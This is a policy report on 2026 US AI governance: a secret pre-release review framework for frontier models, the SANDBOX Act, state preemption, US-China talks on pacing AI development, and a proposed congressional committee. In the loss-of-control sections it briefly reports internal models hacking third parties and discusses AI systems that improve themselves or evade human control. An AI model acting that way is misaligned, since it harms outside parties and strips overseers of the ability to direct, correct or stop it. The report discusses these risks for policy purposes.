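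Officials finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. They briefed selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the others did not know its contents. Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the models would be kept in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would share the work. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks used to decide which models need review are classified.

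Conner granted that no single step amounts to licensing, and based his case on how the steps combine. A company can treat a request as voluntary only if it can refuse without being punished, and after June 12 every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market with almost no warning. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, the company had good reason to treat the request as an instruction. It then waited for their approval before releasing the model widely, as a company would if it needed a licence.

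OpenAI's motive for agreeing is the least certain part of this. Conner wrote that the company had certainly taken note of what happened to Anthropic, but it might have agreed anyway because it was concerned about the model or wanted good relations with Washington. Altman was evidently disappointed, which gives some support to Conner's reading. Anthropic's motive needs no guessing, because the Commerce Department's letter imposed a licence requirement, though only for exports.

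Conner also conceded, as many critics of the administration would not, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It would have been hard for him to say otherwise, because in 2023 and 2024 he had urged the White House to prepare to stop a dangerous system. But in 2024 he and his co-authors had wanted safeguards, including public notice, whereas the Commerce Department acted by secret letter. His objection in 2026 was to unchecked use of the power by a president with a record of retaliation, and he has been fairly consistent about that. The episode also shows how easily an administration can adopt the broad reading of old statutes that CAP had encouraged and leave out the safeguards.

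Conner described two ways the administration could abuse the framework. The framework gives "trusted partners" early access to new models, and nobody outside the process knows who qualifies. The administration could therefore secretly approve the Republican National Committee and reject its Democratic counterpart, giving one party better tools before election day. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The public would have no way of finding out if either happened. Conner presented both as hypothetical and cited no evidence that either had occurred.

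Two months later, in the October 13 Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The administration's case

The administration describes its policy as a light touch. Trump opened the June order by attributing American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his own refusal to stifle the industry with regulation. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping that lead. Officials have stressed that companies take part by choice, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

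A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous from the day it is released, and a few weeks' notice gives defenders time to repair their systems. Even the Tech Policy Press article, which criticises the secrecy, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. The delays were also short compared with those in most licensing systems. A Semafor column suggested that the government had little to hide because it had not yet worked out how to evaluate these models. Officials could reasonably keep the test questions secret, since developers might train their models to pass published ones, but that doesn't explain why they would conceal the rules for choosing trusted partners.

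### Conner's remedy and its rivals

Conner wanted hearings as soon as Congress returned from its August recess, or in the next Congress if the current one was too afraid of upsetting the administration. He also wanted a law setting out a clear process and requirements for frontier models. The law might expressly allow the president to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review, and perhaps to a congressional override. These limits would apply whichever statute the president relied on, so he could not avoid them by returning to export controls. Conner named two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of such a law.

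He left important details open, including how dangerous a model would have to be and how long "temporary" could last. The override would be difficult because a 1983 Supreme Court decision prevents Congress from canceling executive action by its own vote alone. Congress must pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A restriction that expired unless Congress renewed it would be a stronger check.

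Judicial review can be too slow to help AI developers. Anthropic sued in March and was still in court in the autumn. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, argued that developers earn back their costs in the few months before competitors catch up with a new model. A company that won its case after half a year might have missed most of that period.

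Ball had made the licensing argument well before Conner. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he recalled saying, when Trump signed the June order, that its voluntary testing was really compulsory preapproval. He added that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approved. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that officials had imposed the export controls with about 90 minutes' notice. His move to OpenAI gives him an interest in quick releases, but he was also criticising an administration whose AI policy he had helped to shape. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had also used Conner's phrase, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, on June 29.

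In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and said it might be worse than a Food and Drug Administration for AI. He dislikes FDA-style preapproval, but it at least ties decisions to specific technical risks, and companies know the process in advance. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back, and it says officials had tested them beforehand and assured it that they were safe.

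Despite their different politics, Londoño and Conner both want Congress to define the power and subject its use to outside checks. They disagree about how much else the law should do. Londoño would limit the law to significant risks and leave development to industry, while Conner wants requirements for frontier models in general, bans on the most harmful uses of AI and measures on job losses. A narrow bill on emergency restrictions could in principle win support from both camps, and it would address the abuse that worries Conner most. His other aims would have to wait, possibly for a long time given Congress's record on technology.

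### Waivers for companies and limits on states

The power to grant companies exemptions gives a president as much leverage over them as the power to impose restrictions. On September 22, Conner and Nicole Alvarez published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a Center for American Progress report on a bill that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had introduced a year earlier. They argued that the bill used innovation as cover for an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

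A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Under Cruz's bill, a company would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule for its AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond. If it missed the deadline, the company would get the waiver automatically, and if the agency refused, the office's director could overrule it, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the bill. A waiver would last up to two years and could be extended to a total of ten. The programme would end after twelve years, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*.

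The definitions make the bill much broader than its title suggests. The text in AGORA's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) covers any product that uses AI "in whole or in part", which will soon describe most products. It also covers rules that a statute expressly requires an agency to make, so the White House could exempt one company from a protection that Congress had ordered. As an example of what businesses might request, Lawfare cites the Chamber of Commerce's recommendation to relax lenders' duty to explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. The law firm Steptoe, in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion*, thinks waivers could even extend to export controls on AI. If so, the White House could use those controls against one developer and lift them for its rival. Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, sees the bill as part of a wider pattern in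 which the administration controls companies by granting individual exemptions.

Supporters reply that old rules often block useful products for no good reason. The James Madison Institute compares the programme to clinical trials and says it would show Congress which regulations protect people and which only get in the way. The Cato Institute adds that a standing programme would let regulators adapt quickly in a crisis such as a pandemic. Cruz says that the bill preserves accountability, and Steptoe notes that existing consumer claims would survive a waiver. The case for experiments is good, but it does not require letting a White House office overrule the agency that understands the risk. A sandbox in which agencies kept their veto would produce much the same evidence with less room for favouritism.

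Cruz's wider framework also aims to prevent what he called a patchwork of burdensome and often conflicting state rules, according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee. The usual means is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Trump had already issued an executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that state lawmakers of both parties said they would keep passing such laws. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to deny federal funds for the order.

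At an event on April 29, 2026, CAP described preemption of state laws on AI, child safety and privacy as the wrong path to meaningful federal legislation, and wanted Congress to focus on the issues that such a law should address. Cruz's complaint has some merit, since a company that sells nationwide may have to comply with many different state laws, and a strong federal standard would solve that. But if Congress displaced the state laws without replacing their protections, people would lose those protections. In June 2026 the press reported a possible deal in which technology companies would support online safety bills in return for some preemption. Some advocates of light regulation also opposed this trade. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* urged the companies to refuse it.

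## Proposals on loss of control of AI, late 2026

The law Conner wanted in August would settle who may restrict a dangerous model, but it would not help if nobody were able to stop the model. In September 2026 he turned to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. He wrote the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) with Damian Murphy, the center's senior vice president for national security and international policy, and Jonathan Fritz, a senior fellow on China. They asked the American and Chinese governments to use AI talks planned for that month to discuss "pacing the frontier", meaning deliberately moderating the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

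### Why they wanted to slow development

Conner, Murphy and Fritz were mainly concerned about automated AI research and development, the use of AI systems to build their successors. If a model can do this work, each version helps produce the next one sooner, and people have less time to understand each version before it is replaced. The process could end in recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself without human help, but they thought people might lose control well before that point. They also thought safety research was short of time rather than chips, energy or money.

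The first part of this argument has better evidence than the rest. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but concluded that researchers understand much less about how far automation would accelerate AI or what risks it would bring. The institute still favoured some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

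More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter that summer, warning that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They urged the American government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, but didn't explain how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signatories know the technology well and many would lose money in a slowdown, so their warning deserves more weight than a similar one from the companies' critics.

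In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. Both paused training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Neither adopted a formal pause. Anthropic said it wanted a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordination. Competitors could overtake a company that slows down alone, which is a good reason to involve governments.

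### Self-interest instead of trust

Conner, Murphy and Fritz argued that serious talks required mutual self-interest rather than trust. The Trump administration disliked regulation, but its de facto licensing of frontier models suggested that it would act when a model alarmed it. The Chinese Communist Party's main goal is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Conner and his co-authors thought party leaders probably felt able to manage Chinese companies and worried more that an American company, under pressure from investors, would rush out a model it could not control. That would give China a selfish reason to ask how the United States planned to prevent this.

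This account of the party's thinking is plausible but largely inferred. The best evidence in the report is a speech in which President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. The report also draws on a post by China's state broadcaster that was widely interpreted as setting conditions for the talks. In it, the broadcaster asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules also applied to American companies.

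The paper judged the second condition mostly met, because the government had already restricted American models but not Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also cited an Illinois law requiring independent audits of frontier models. This assessment was generous to Washington, since the audits do not start until 2028 and the federal framework was still secret, which the paper itself criticized.

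Self-interest gives governments a stronger reason to talk than to slow AI development. A government gains from testing its own models, or from having a number to call in an emergency, whatever its rival does. It gains much less from slowing its companies if the rival's keep going, and each side would be tempted to agree and then cheat. A pacing agreement would therefore need a way to check compliance. The authors mentioned critics who think compliance can't be monitored, but replied only that other experts and officials saw an opportunity for cooperation.

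### What the report asked for

The report recommended that American officials begin with a technical briefing on OpenAI's July incident and take questions from the Chinese delegation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had argued that honestly showing China what Americans were observing was a powerful way to influence it. The officials would then ask outright whether China was open to developing ways of pacing AI. The report proposed five deliverables if the answer was yes.

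- **An "AI red phone".** The two governments would use it to share urgent safety concerns in real time. The authors admitted that earlier hotlines between the two countries had a mixed history.
- **A definition of "genuine security threat".** It would start narrow and identify the dangers that should lead both sides to pace development.
- **A working group.** Officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations would meet again before the end of the year. They would explore a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of seriously harmful capabilities. The United States would consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism.
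- **Open publication of alignment and control research.** Alignment research tries to make models act as people intend, and control research tries to keep them safe even when they do not.
- **A joint presidential statement.** Trump and Xi would express concern about loss of control and commit to further dialogue on pacing.

The definition matters most, because without one neither government would know when it was supposed to act. The definition would also be easy to obstruct. The paper cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways.

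### Publishing safety research without China

The report suggested that the United States might benefit from publishing some safety research even if China published none. An uncontrolled Chinese model could harm people anywhere, so Americans would benefit if Chinese developers had better methods of keeping models under control. Developers could also build these methods into open-weight models used around the world. The report added that better safety techniques give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage.

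For this to work, Chinese developers would have to adopt the methods. They have some reason to, since a model that ignores instructions is a poor product. The methods would also have to add much more safety than capability. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) gave the example of a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, which the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use.

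Some techniques would fail that test. Training models on human feedback, which grew partly out of alignment research, also made chatbots far more useful. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it. Publication could also speed up development, because a company that is holding back a model it cannot control might release it once someone publishes a method that seems to work.

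The claim is therefore convincing for research that mainly adds safety, but not for all alignment research. The paper's wording on one-sided publication is careful, saying only that there "might be" practices worth sharing. Its request that both countries commit to publishing their latest alignment and control research is less careful, because the paper proposes no test for deciding what to withhold.

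### Bessent and the case for narrower talks

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, had rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. Conner, Murphy and Fritz replied that his argument depended on an assumption about China that the talks could test. They wanted both governments to have real options if human control began to fail, but did not ask either to agree to a pause. Their reply answers Bessent's objection to raising the subject, but if China did agree to pause, he could still reasonably ask how anyone would know that it had done so.

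R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before Trump and Xi met in May, set out that problem in more detail. It advised the United States to talk but sign nothing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the main naval powers. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and, while still a party to it, secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street thought AI would be harder to monitor than warships, because inspectors can measure a ship's tonnage but have no comparable measure of what a model can do.

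R Street's advice conflicts less with CAP's report than its title suggests. R Street welcomed crisis channels and praised the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, so it would have little reason to oppose the red phone. The two disagree over the definition and the working group. CAP intended the definition to lead to "steps to pace the frontier", though it did not propose a binding agreement, and R Street feared that discussion would lead to constraints in this way.

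*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) proposed regular technical exchanges in which neither side bargained for concessions. The first topics would be cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models would have to wait until the two sides had built some trust. The paper also proposed that both delegations include technical experts. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion strayed into politics and trade.

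MacCarthy and Schonander saw value in declarations. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government already had its own reasons for the policy, so they had to negotiate only the timing and context of the announcement. A joint statement about loss of control could work the same way. A promise to discuss slowing development would be harder to obtain, since neither government had adopted that as its own policy.

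Sheehan called his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, while officials compared threats, tests and safeguards. Like CAP, he thought trust was unnecessary. Talks could show whether Chinese officials had thought seriously about a risk, even if they could not prove that the officials would keep a promise. He conceded that this might not be enough if the technology became much more dangerous. His approach is the safest starting point, but it does not solve the problem that concerned CAP most, because a country acting alone still has little reason to slow down.

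Some senators wanted more than CAP did. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues asked for a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

### What the September talks produced

The United States and China discussed AI, although one earlier report had denied that they would. On September 16, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing risks it shared with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), called the talks successful. China's Commerce Ministry later described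 the AI discussion as the two countries' first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a further AI dialogue for November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel closely matches CAP's first request, and the November date meets part of the third. The governments announced no definition of a genuine security threat, no commitment to publish safety research and no joint presidential statement on loss of control. They did agree to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but agreeing on a term does not establish which of the technology's dangers should trigger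 action.

The channel is not good evidence of CAP's influence, because R Street had recommended crisis channels in the spring and the two governments had been preparing a dialogue on AI since May. Trump soon moved in the opposite direction on pacing. Before the talks, his administration had floated asking American and Chinese companies to "police themselves" against AI-driven cyberattacks, which Conner, Murphy and Fritz considered inadequate. On September 29, Broadband Breakfast carried an Associated Press report that leading technology companies had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development and that Trump had promised the government would not limit it.

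### A joint select committee of Congress

In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress for the session starting in January 2027. By early December, CAP was asking Congress to address the potential threat from automated AI research and development, which its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) described as serious and time-sensitive enough to require decisive action.

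A standing committee is a permanent committee of one chamber that has authority over set subjects and can send bills to the full chamber for a vote. A select committee is usually temporary, and the chamber that creates it decides its powers. Many can only investigate and recommend. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, for example, held a hearing on AI in June 2025 (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025), but it cannot send its own bills to the House floor. A joint select committee has members from both chambers and can keep them from duplicating work, but both must agree to create it.

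CAP bases its case for a special committee on urgency. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has pointed out that AI falls within the work of every standing committee in the Senate. A broad bill may therefore need the cooperation of several chairs, any of whom can delay it. In September, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated body because Congress was struggling to keep pace with the technology.

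Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal in a November 19 letter to Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer, who were competing to become majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a select committee of the Senate alone that would "complement" the existing committees. Van Hollen replied with a plan closer to CAP's, for a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Van Hollen also proposed restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave Congress technical advice.

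Both senators went further than CAP had in September on recursive self-improvement. Hickenlooper suggested considering a ban, and Van Hollen wanted to prohibit forms of self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. An American ban would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, the outcome Bessent and R Street wanted to avoid.

Lawmakers who already have authority over AI can object that a new committee would waste time, because it would have to find members and staff in early 2027, when existing committees could already be working on bills. Cantwell had published her own six-principle plan for governing frontier AI in October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs so that they could "hit the ground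 running" in January, his spokesperson told Giella. If the new committee could only make recommendations, it would send them to the same chairs, who might resent losing control of the subject.

The history of special bodies on AI supports this objection. Schumer's AI forums led to a Senate roadmap in 2024, and a bipartisan House task force reported later that year, but neither resulted in a general AI law. A new committee would need stronger powers to do better, though such powers can't make the two parties agree. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee to reduce the federal deficit and guaranteed that any bill it approved would get a vote in both chambers, without amendments, by a fixed date. This kept other committees from blocking a bill, but the members never agreed on one.

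Legislation will need support from both parties in 2027. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills and further from a veto-proof majority. A joint committee with committed Republican members could help find those votes. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* warned that populists in both parties might unite behind pauses in AI development, and favoured a coalition combining safeguards and safety research with faster AI adoption. Who sits on the committee could therefore determine whether it tries to slow automated AI research.
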